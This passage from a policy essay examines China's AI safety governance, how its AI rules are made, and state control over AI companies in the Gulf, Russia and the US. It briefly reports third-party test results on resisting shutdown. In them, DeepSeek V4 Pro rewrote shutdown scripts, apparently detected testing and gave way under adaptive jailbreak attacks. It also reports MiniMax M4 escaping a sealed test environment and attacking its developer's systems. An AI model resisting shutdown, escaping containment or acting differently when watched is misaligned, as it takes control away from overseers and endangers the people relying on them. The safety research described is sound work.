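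The committee attributes these examples to industry reports and names no companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins of this kind in 2026, so Chinese regulators may be learning about loss of control partly because American developers publish their failures. The regulators' document doesn't mention any similar incidents at Chinese developers.

The new framework calls for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, but it also makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and doesn't oblige any developer to test for the behaviour it describes. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about the second version, says the regulator had not rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and was using the yearly updates to keep its influence. This may be changing, as officials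 said in November 2026 that they were preparing legislation, as well as safety standards covering development to deployment, though AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable.

Even binding rules depend on when officials choose to enforce them. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on AI treaties, cites Concordia AI's 2025 finding that Chinese regulators enforce AI rules in campaigns that are "selective and uneven".

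### Who tests Chinese models and who sees the results

China has no single equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and publishes many of its findings. According to another study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to such institutes, though in Chinese it is called a research network. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that the association hosted the event's first plenary session on AI safety in Shanghai that July. There, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Such sessions usefully publicize the risks but don't identify which models are dangerous.

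According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework with Concordia AI in 2025, along with results from its own tests for frontier risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry, runs regular safety assessments that companies can register for. It has found high risks in Chinese models, but most of the published results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

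Officials and researchers can use anonymous results to see how the industry is doing, but a hospital can't use them to choose between two models. Anonymity also protects the worst developer from losing customers. One argument for it is that companies might refuse to register if a bad result could embarrass them, but a state that can require filing could require registration too.

Chinese authorities can be open about some dangers. AI Safety in China reports that after problems with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts on a user's computer, users forwarded an official warning more than 100,000 times on the messaging app WeChat. The national cybersecurity emergency team then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. An Austrian programmer created OpenClaw, so the warning didn't embarrass a Chinese developer or the officials who had approved its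 product. A similar warning about DeepSeek would be much stronger evidence of openness.

The people who understand a problem may also be unable to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, those who know most about testing models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the skills to test them. An American tester can still take a finding to a newspaper, an option a Chinese tester may not have.

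Independent researchers could fill some of the gap. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But most of the research groups are at universities, and it is unclear how much money reaches researchers outside universities. A professor whose university depends on the state can publish a new testing method fairly safely, but accusing a favoured company of hiding an accident would be riskier.

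### What developers publish

Chinese developers publish few safety results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results published by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

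These figures make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. The count starts in 2021, so it includes models from before such tests were common, and it gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship. Companies may also have tested models privately. SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way, so the figures can't show the size of the gap between the two countries. A fair comparison would check only what each company had published by launch day for its most capable model in a given year.

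Companies' safety promises have not made up for the lack of results. In 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. DeepSeek did not join a second round of domestic commitments.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. If so, they will test what regulators ask about, which is mostly content. Several people told the society that American limits on chip sales make this worse, because companies short of computing power use less of it for testing. That is plausible, but the argument also serves the interests of companies that want the chips.

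DeepSeek became much more open in late 2026. It paid Concordia AI to test one of its models and had no say over the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested, which included cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant tests without guardrails (separate protections around the model) and in 12% with them.

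Concordia AI also tried to get around the model's safeguards with adaptive attacks. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 points, but they don't come with downloaded weights. The testers advise caution about the shutdown results because the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, which may lead a model to behave better than usual or respond as if the scenario were a game.

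A Chinese organisation was able to publish these results about China's most famous AI company, so technical safety is apparently not a forbidden subject. Still, DeepSeek chose to commission the study, and the report appeared on 26 November, about three months after the August date in the model's name. The testers had only online access to the model, so they couldn't examine what DeepSeek's staff had seen during training.

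A week later DeepSeek published a policy for managing serious risks. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the company will sort each new model into one of three levels for each type of risk. Level 1 covers models less capable than the best open model, level 2 covers those that match or exceed it, and level 3 covers those that match the best models available through controlled services. DeepSeek will test models without guardrails before releasing their weights, and an internal ethics committee must approve any release at level 2 or above.

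These levels are relative, so they change as other developers release stronger models. A model that could help someone build a weapon would be at level 1 if a rival had already published the weights of a stronger model. Models at level 1 still have to pass safety tests, but the extra scrutiny ends even as the whole industry becomes more dangerous. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and teams, and it invites outside experts only when it thinks they are necessary. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

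In December, MiniMax went further and disclosed that its M4 model could break some modern encryption schemes, escape from a sealed test environment and attack the company's own computer systems. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax removed some abilities from the public version and will offer them only to a few approved research institutions in China. The state newspaper Global Times published this account as a sign of corporate responsibility, and a developer also has commercial reasons to advertise how powerful its model is. Even so, companies in any country rarely disclose that their own model can attack their systems.

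### The case for central command

China's Communist Party has its own reasons to prevent an AI system from escaping human control. It has spent decades making sure that no organisation in the country can act independently of it, and an AI that ignored shutdown orders would be doing exactly that. A company might gamble on a risky model because it would keep the profits while others bore most of the damage. The Party's leaders have to worry about damage to the whole country, because a disaster could end their rule.

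Beijing could order every Chinese developer to stop on the same day, so none would fall behind another. No court would delay the order, and state-owned telecoms companies could disconnect anyone who ignored it. A developer that pauses while its rivals continue may lose customers and staff. Liu recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted that risk in 2026, when OpenAI paused some training and Anthropic put off training its next model.

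Chinese officials have moved quickly on AI before. They published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT (Wu and Liu, 2023, *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*). During the national university entrance exam in June 2025, the rival companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot all stopped their chatbots from reading photographs so that pupils couldn't use this popular feature to cheat. They restored it a few days later. Officials may have ordered the shutdown, or the companies may have anticipated their wishes.

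That is probably the clearest example of a rapid halt, but it was temporary, required little sacrifice and addressed a danger everyone understood. Self-driving cars are a harder case because carmakers had expected approval for more advanced systems in 2025 and were preparing to mass-produce the vehicles. The Star reports that regulators slowed the approvals after a crash that March killed three students in a Xiaomi car using assisted driving. Officials put safety ahead of an industry they wanted to grow, but only after deaths that were impossible to hide.

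There seems to be no public case of Beijing stopping a frontier model because of dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Perhaps no Chinese model has been dangerous enough yet, or Beijing halted one privately. Free countries can also act fast, as Washington did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models. The ability to stop all domestic rivals together is therefore a stronger argument for central command than speed.

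It is unclear how much China's leaders worry about losing control of AI. Xi Jinping spoke of AI "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in July 2026, his first known reference to it as a risk specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. DigiChina adds that he did not necessarily mean what AI safety researchers mean by the term. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

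Chinese officials have several times put growth ahead of stricter rules. Draft rules for companion chatbots in December 2025 would have required developers to train them only on government-approved information. The final version dropped requirements that industry would have struggled to meet, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But it also strengthened protections for children, including a complete ban on virtual partners for minors, so officials were not simply giving in to companies.

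Rivalry with the United States adds to this pressure. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026, some American developers were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese ones were making their open models better at cyber tasks. Zhipu said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws and presented GLM-5.3 as a help to defenders. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu also delayed releasing that model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Beijing can stop Chinese developers from racing one another, but China would lose more from a halt if American developers, which Beijing can't stop, continued.

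Open weights also make it hard to halt a model quickly, because nobody can recall them. A halt would have to come before release, when only the developer and perhaps a few officials know what the model can do.

Central command works only if bad news reaches the centre in time, and news of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan arrived weeks late. Wu and Liu add that when a state builds AI into every part of society, one weakness can quickly become a national crisis. AI problems can also spread faster than a virus, so a delay of weeks could do more harm.

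Even without a free press, China could get better at finding and reporting AI safety problems. *Local detours on a narrow path* points to the country's civil nuclear industry, by most accounts a success, where regulators are not truly independent but have concentrated on competence, transparency and oversight. For AI, China could start by having CAICT publish its results with the models' names and by extending the incident reporting rules to cover what developers find in their own tests. Neither change would threaten the Party's rule, though both would somewhat embarrass the companies it favours.

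## Who can still change AI policy inside China

Someone in China would have to propose reforms like these and persuade officials to adopt them. Chinese voters can't replace those officials, but people outside the government have helped write some AI rules and soften others.

### How an AI rule is made

China's first binding AI rules took effect in March 2022. They cover recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news feeds and shopping apps. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) found that Xi Jinping and other top leaders set general priorities, while mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies worked out most of the content.

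The process began with the Party's own complaint about algorithms choosing the news. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, said that his news app Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief because its algorithm gave readers what interested them. This was a problem for the Party, which had always been able to hold a person responsible for which headlines ran. Its newspaper, the People's Daily, rebutted Zhang that month, and in 2017 the paper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. Regulators punished ByteDance in 2018. In 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings).

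Approval from the top of the Party came before the drafting. In December 2020 the Central Committee, which brings together the Party's senior officials, listed both technologies in a five-year outline for new legislation. The CAC, which belongs to both the Party and the government, then wrote the rules in four steps:

1. One of its bureaus wrote a draft with help from outside experts. A single rule can involve more than a hundred of them, and some write passages themselves.
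2. The CAC's other bureaus commented, followed by other ministries.
3. The CAC published the draft and invited comments from the public.
4. The ministries commented on a revised version, and some of them signed the final text.

Most of this happens in private, so Sheehan had to infer parts of it from the published texts and from conversations with advisers.

### From a magazine article to a national rule

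The rules on recommendation algorithms also protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled by algorithms, a subject far from the CAC's usual concerns. Advisers who worked on the rules told Sheehan that these protections came from a magazine article. In September 2020 *Renwu*, which belongs to a state-owned publisher, described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me kept cutting the time allowed for each delivery. The two companies together had 98% of China's food delivery market. Their drivers ran red lights to keep up, and some died. The article drew on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists.

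It caused a public outcry, and state media joined in. In July 2021 seven agencies told the delivery companies to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times, and the national rules followed. An engineering manager at one of the companies told Sheehan that changing the algorithm became a top priority. Meituan now says it calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Anecdotal evidence suggests the work is still gruelling.

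The drivers had much less success. Police often detained strike leaders, and they arrested a prominent organiser soon after a driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages in January 2021. The government was willing to fix the problem but not to let workers organise to demand a solution. It also helped the journalists that they were accusing private companies. An equally thorough article about police software would probably have been received differently.

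Companies can influence the rules too. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed replacing "deepfake" with the more neutral "deep synthesis", a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. The CAC adopted the term in its next set of rules. This may have partly backfired on Tencent, because the broader term brought many more products under regulation.

### What changed in the 2023 rules for generative AI

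The CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and the final version in July. Sun and Zeng compare the two texts in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, and the law firm Cooley describes a further change, to identity checks, in *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services*.

| Subject | April draft | July final |
|---|---|---|
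| Training data | Developers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Developers must take effective steps to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Prevent it from recurring within three months, for example by retraining | Stop it, remove it and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | All public services | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
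| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Checking users' real identity | Required | Requirement dropped |
| Use inside a company | Unclear | Not covered |
| Fines under the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

Several of these changes match what critics had asked for in public. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, by Sun and Zeng, reports that seven Chinese scholars wanted security assessments only for services that really could sway or mobilise the public. Industry representatives and lawyers objected that nobody could guarantee the accuracy of data from the open internet. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that Baidu, which had released a limited version of its Ernie Bot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Sun and Zeng also name Xiaomi, the facial recognition companies SenseTime,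 Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk, and research institutes linked to the industry ministry.

It is harder to say how much each of them mattered. The CAC approved the final text on 23 May, thirteen days after the comment period closed, so it either revised the draft very quickly or had started revising before the period ended.

Some changes went against the companies. Inspectors gained the power to demand training data and algorithms, whereas the draft had required only descriptions. The bans on political content remained. Critics succeeded mainly where a requirement was expensive or technically impossible to meet and they could present their objections as help for an industry the government wanted to grow.

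### What changed in the 2026 rules for companion chatbots

The rules for companion chatbots and other human-like AI went through a similar revision. The CAC published a draft in December 2025, and five agencies issued the final text in April 2026.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | April 2026 final |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Those that imitate a person and interact emotionally with users | Only those with continuing emotional interaction, which normally excludes customer service, work assistants and study tools |
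| A user who threatens suicide | A human must take over the conversation | The company must offer help and alert a guardian or emergency contact |
| Imitating an elderly user's relatives | Banned | No ban |
| Training models on users' chats | Needs separate consent | Needs separate consent only if the chats contain sensitive personal information |
| Serious safety risks | Restrict the service, keep records and tell the authorities | Restrict the service and keep records |
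| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed if a guardian agrees | Banned |
| Fines under the rules themselves | None | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers |

The narrower scope probably matters most to companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had pointed out that the draft might apply only to AI companions, or to nearly every chatbot. Jia and Long (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, had written that "emotional interaction" might need a clearer definition. The draft caused heated discussion among Chinese AI specialists, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, but there is less evidence than in 2023 about who persuaded the CAC. Cost is a plausible reason for dropping the human takeover, since a company with millions of users would have needed trained staff at all hours.

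As in 2023, companies won little change to the political requirements. The final text drops the requirement that training data reflect traditional Chinese culture, but the data must still conform to "socialist core values".

The final text drops the duty to tell the authorities about serious risks, which makes it easier for companies to keep problems to themselves. Companies will still have to give officials a safety assessment when a service launches, changes substantially, reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, or may endanger national security or the public interest. If a company discovers another serious danger between assessments, it must respond, for example by restricting or suspending the service, and keep records, but it doesn't have to tell the authorities.

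Scholars can criticise rules even after they take effect. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese university journal article on regulating humanlike AI services, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the new definitions are imprecise and that the protections for vulnerable people should take mental health into account. They accept the government's aims and suggest better ways to achieve them, which is probably the safest kind of criticism.

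Scholars have had less success with a general AI law. According to Morrison Foerster's *China*, the State Council put one on its 2023 legislative plan. Legal scholars then circulated Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, a complete draft that would have let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases. China still had no such law in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026).

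### When agencies and local governments compete

Companies and scholars have a better chance of changing AI policy if part of the government shares their goals. China's divided bureaucracy, which political scientists call fragmented authoritarianism, gives them several potential allies. The Cyberspace Administration of China concentrates on controlling information, the industry ministry and the planning agency on growth, and the commerce ministry on trade.

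The planning agency gained influence over AI after 2022, when the economy was weak. It signed the final 2023 rules second, behind the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and signed second again on the companion chatbot rules. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures affects agencies' budgets and officials' careers. The final 2023 rules added three articles in favour of innovation to the draft, though lobbying by companies could also explain those.

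In the clearest case of an agency changing a rule, the change made the rule stricter. In 2021, China's market regulator, which enforces competition law, was running a campaign against the large internet companies. It did not sign the August draft of the recommendation-algorithm rules, but it did sign the final version, which added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition. Sheehan thinks the regulator most likely asked for the ban in return for its support.

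Agencies can also compete to look tough. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores remove Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator then permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes. A company looking for a friendly agency may therefore find another that wants to punish it.

The industry ministry has influence partly because the CAC has limited technical expertise. In 2019, the ministry's think tank, CAICT, led the committee that advised the CAC on algorithms. The commerce ministry and the planning agency have overlapping powers. The commerce ministry announced the first review of Meta's purchase of Manus, but an office of the planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal. Nothing public shows that the two disagreed about the outcome.

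Beijing sets the goals for AI policy, but Cheng and Lim find that provinces and cities have a lot of freedom in how they pursue them. Shenzhen used that freedom when it let Meituan start drone deliveries before national approval.

Local officials can also be stricter than Beijing requires. In 2025 authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Provincial officials who fear losing their most famous company have their own reasons to impose such controls. It is unclear whether Beijing asked for them.

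### What courts and complaints can achieve

Chinese courts rule on AI mostly in disputes between private parties. In 2020 a court in Hangzhou ordered a safari park to delete the facial data of Guo Bing, a legal scholar, and pay him 1,038 yuan. He had sued after the park told annual pass holders to use facial recognition at the gate. The following year the Supreme People's Court issued national guidance for civil cases about facial recognition.

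Judges have also ruled on who owns what AI produces. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court found that a man held the copyright in a picture he had made with an AI program. The law firm Haldanes wrote in 2024 that the case law on this was not yet entirely conclusive.

People who can't afford to sue can complain to the company or the authorities. The companion chatbot rules require companies to set a clear procedure and deadline for answering complaints, and to cover complaint handling in their safety assessments. Officials can learn from complaints about problems that no newspaper has covered. Complaints have the most effect when many people share them. In August 2019 the face-swapping app Zao became hugely popular and then alarmed the public, which probably explains why the CAC issued rules on fake video that November.

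Suing the state is much harder. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets people challenge a particular decision by a government body, such as a fine or a refused licence. But they can't ask a court to strike down a regulation or a ministry's rules, and courts don't hear cases about acts of state in areas such as defence and foreign affairs. The law doesn't cover the Party's own bodies either.

A developer could sue over a fine but could not get a court to cancel the content rules behind it. It would also have to consider that its next product might need the same regulator's approval. To challenge police facial recognition in court, a person has to identify a decision that affected them personally, which is difficult if the police never tell them that a camera picked them out. There seems to be no public case of a Chinese court making the police stop using an AI system.

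### Whether Beijing tightens and loosens in cycles

Timing also affects whom regulators listen to. Baidu's objections in 2023 might have failed two years earlier, when regulators were fining and investigating the largest technology companies.

Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing loosens its AI policy when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. From 2017 to early 2020 it invested heavily and made few rules. It then cracked down until late 2022, confident in its facial recognition companies and in an economy that grew 8.4% in 2021. ChatGPT ended that confidence just as growth fell to about 3%, and regulators became more flexible. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, China's AI looked strong while its economy looked weak. This combination was new, so Singer and Sheehan did not predict which way policy would go.

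Angela Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, is more worried about periods of loose policy. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, buys their products and supplies them with data, so it has little reason to regulate them strictly. In her view, the 2023 rules gave the public little protection and mainly signalled support for the industry. Problems that officials neglect could grow into accidents or even disasters. Policy can also change abruptly. In the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, regulators moved with unprecedented speed, which frightened investors away from consumer technology.

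The two accounts agree on much of the history, and both attribute the leniency of 2023 partly to the weak economy. They differ on what would end a lenient period. Singer and Sheehan point to growing confidence, while Zhang's argument suggests that leniency ends when a neglected problem becomes a threat to stability.

The evidence from 2026 only partly fits the first account. After DeepSeek's two large funding rounds, the leading developers no longer faced the shortage of private investment that Singer and Sheehan described in 2025. Beijing did tighten its control over AI staff, foreign takeovers and exports, but it also relaxed much of the companion chatbot draft and promised near-immediate approval for open-source releases. Singer and Sheehan could reply that conflicting signals should produce a mixed policy, but then their account would fit almost any policy. Beijing seems instead to have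 become stricter about who owns Chinese AI and where it goes, while giving companies more freedom over the products they sell.

The April 2023 draft also fits poorly with the idea of a cycle. The CAC proposed its strictest rules five months after ChatGPT showed that China was behind, and it softened them only after scholars and companies objected. Feeling behind gave these critics an argument that officials were ready to accept, but it did not loosen the policy automatically.

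Zhang's account fits the Manus case best. Officials let the company move to Singapore in 2025, then reversed its sale to Meta after it had gone through, though the trigger was a foreign takeover rather than an accident. The account fits companion chatbots less well, because their regulation looks more like steady rule-making than neglect followed by panic. Jia and Long mention media reports that extreme incidents had sped up regulation, but the CAC still published a draft, took comments and gave companies three months to comply. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes other measures that officials issued in the same few weeks of spring 2026, including rules on ethics reviews for AI research, standards for humanoid robots and a draft on digital avatars.

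Zhang's warning applies better to dangerous capabilities and loss of control, where China still relies mostly on guidance. By early December 2026 there had been no crackdown on AI companies like the one of 2020 to 2022, but she doesn't predict when one would come. A serious AI accident in China would be the best test of her view against Singer and Sheehan's. If Singer and Sheehan are right, Beijing's response would depend on how strong the economy and the AI companies looked. On Zhang's view, regulators would probably act abruptly even in a weak economy, and companies that had helped write the previous rules might have little say in the new ones.

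## State power over AI companies in the Gulf, Russia and the United States

China is both authoritarian and state capitalist, so its example alone can't show which of the two makes a company unable to refuse the state. Three other cases help separate the two. In the Gulf monarchies, the state or the ruling family owns the main AI companies. Russia is also authoritarian, but its leading AI developers include both a state-controlled bank and a privately owned company. The United States is a democracy with mostly private companies, though its government has recently taken shares in some of them and given orders to others.

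A company that objects to a state demand can sue, complain in public, move abroad, or refuse and accept the loss of business.

### Gulf companies that belong to the rulers

In Abu Dhabi, a few people run the government, its investment funds and its AI companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. He also chairs G42, the country's main AI company, and MGX, an AI investment fund that G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded in 2024. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, chairs the trustees of MBZUAI, a state-funded university that builds its own language models. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' rule for awkward cases would count the university as part of the State.

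Saudi Arabia's arrangement is simpler. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the AI company Humain, which he launched in May 2025, and its owner, the kingdom's Public Investment Fund.

The chief executives of G42 and Humain are professional managers from outside the ruling families, and a royal chairman can presumably replace them at will. Much of the companies' money comes from oil, through the state funds. G42 also has foreign shareholders, including Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. He can object to a decision, but as one director representing a minority shareholder, he can't block it alone.

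The refusal test gives an odd result for G42, because if the Emirati security services asked the company for its users' conversations, the national security adviser would be on both sides of the request. If a Chinese security agency asked DeepSeek for the same thing, Liang Wenfeng might at least want to refuse. G42 was never separate enough from the government to have a public dispute with it, so the absence of such disputes is little evidence of whether its managers are afraid.

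Private ownership would not necessarily protect a Gulf company from state control. In November 2017, in what the government called an anti-corruption campaign, the Saudi authorities detained scores of princes, officials and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel. They released most of them after they agreed to hand over money or other assets. The detainees included Waleed al-Ibrahim, the founder of the broadcaster MBC, and the state ended up with 60% of the company. State ownership in this case resulted from authoritarian rule, because a ruler who can detain owners without a public trial can also acquire their companies.

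Staff may be freer than the companies they work for. Most people who live in the Emirates are foreigners, and many of G42's engineers could therefore go home or take a job elsewhere without the travel approvals that China reportedly requires. G42 has a reason to keep them happy, but being able to leave doesn't give them a say in what the government does with their work.

### What Gulf money buys in American laboratories

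Gulf states also own shares in American AI developers. Abu Dhabi's fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's shares began trading in New York in November 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, describes MGX as one of the main beneficiaries. Qatar's state fund invested in Anthropic three times, in September 2025, in February 2026 and in a later $65 billion round, according to the business news site Zawya.

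These stakes are small. The $65 billion round valued Anthropic at $965 billion including the new money, so all the investors in the round together received about 6.7% of the company. Qatar's fund was not among the ten investors that led or co-led the round.

These funds' stakes in Anthropic carry even less power than their size suggests. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure*, a Fortune article from October 2026, a trust elects most of the board, and a single share that the founders control carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. A fund with 2% of the remaining votes would therefore have about 1% of the total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. The funds are in a similar position to DeepSeek's state investors, who paid for shares that Liang votes.

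American law also discourages foreign governments from seeking more than a passive stake. A federal committee can review even a minority investment in a sensitive technology company if it comes with a board seat or access to confidential technical information, so a fund that wants to avoid review has a reason to forgo both. Owning shares in a laboratory does not entitle a fund to the laboratory's model weights, and it gives Abu Dhabi no right to decide whom Anthropic serves.

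The funds do get a share of the profits, contact with senior executives and possibly some influence over a company that hopes they will invest again. In a 2025 memo to staff that WIRED published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf states soft power that would be hard to resist, but he still favoured taking their money.

The strength of that influence depends on how badly the company needs cash. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, which suggests that no single investor could demand much. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The company will probably need far more money than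 it has, although it can now raise some by selling shares to the public. There seems to be no public case of a Gulf fund changing an American laboratory's policy. The Gulf's need for American chips may well give Washington more influence over G42 than MGX's shares give Abu Dhabi over Anthropic.

### State and private AI developers in Russia

Russia has both a state-controlled and a private AI developer, which makes it useful for judging how much ownership matters. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, develops the GigaChat models. The state owns 50% plus one share, so private investors can't outvote it. The finance minister chairs the supervisory board, and German Gref, a former economy minister, has been chief executive since 2007.

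Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and develops the YandexGPT models, has always been mainly privately owned, but the state still had a way to intervene. In 2009 Yandex gave Sberbank a golden share, which let the bank block the sale of a large stake. In 2019 the company moved this power to a new foundation, which could also temporarily remove managers in matters of national security.

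After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Yandex's Dutch parent company tried to separate itself from Russia. In July 2024 it finished selling the Russian business, which had earned more than 95% of the group's revenue, to Yandex managers and Russian investors for about 475 billion roubles (a little over $5 billion). Russian rules required owners from "unfriendly" countries to sell for at most half their assets' value. The parent kept a few small ventures abroad and became Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI.

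Yandex's co-founder Arkady Volozh called the invasion of Ukraine "barbaric" in August 2023, but he lived in Israel by then and had stepped down as chief executive more than a year earlier. Managers in Moscow who said the same risked prosecution under a 2022 law against discrediting the army.

Refusing the Russian state's demands has had very different consequences at different times. In 2023 a Moscow court fined Yandex 2 million roubles (about $24,000), a trivial sum for a company of its size, for refusing to give the Federal Security Service (FSB) information about users. Pavel Durov, the founder of the social network VKontakte, lost much more. He said he had refused to give the FSB data on the organisers of Ukrainian protest groups and to close the opposition politician Alexei Navalny's page. By April 2014 he had sold his shares, lost his job as chief executive and left the country. Since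 2021, companies close to the state have controlled VKontakte's parent company, whose chief executive is the son of a senior Kremlin official.

Durov was also in a dispute with other shareholders, so the FSB's demands may not fully explain his removal. But the two cases are consistent if the authorities care more about who runs a company than about any single request. The state loses nothing by imposing only a small fine when it can get the data another way, whereas an uncooperative founder of the country's largest social network could refuse again during the next protest.

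Russian rules on domestic technology give the state another source of power over both companies. Government buyers must normally choose from an official register of Russian software, and a 2022 presidential decree barred state bodies from using foreign software in their most important infrastructure from January 2025. These rules protect Sberbank and Yandex from competition with OpenAI and Google, but they also let officials decide which products count as Russian. That isn't always clear with AI. Yandex, for example, started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. If a developer fell out with the authorities, officials could decide that its product no longer qualified, whoever owned its shares.

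### Government shareholdings in the United States

The American government also became a shareholder in August 2025, when it converted grants for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of almost 10%, at a cost of $8.9 billion. Officials argued that the country needs a domestic manufacturer of advanced chips and that taxpayers should share in the profits. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

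The events leading up to the deal show state power more clearly than its terms do. About two weeks before the deal, President Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his investments in Chinese companies. Tan met the president, agreed to the stake and kept his job. Intel also needed the money, so it might have agreed anyway. It then warned investors that having the government as a shareholder could harm its sales abroad.

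The US government has used other tools that resemble China's. In June 2025 it took a golden share in US Steel that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. None of these companies builds frontier models. Anthropic does, and the government put pressure on it without owning a stake.

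### What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that Chesterman recounts soon went beyond a public argument. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The contract terms allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual because Anthropic could not see or stop the Pentagon's use of Claude.

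In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for terms that permitted all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude could not carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's partners, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The court pointed out that invoking the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

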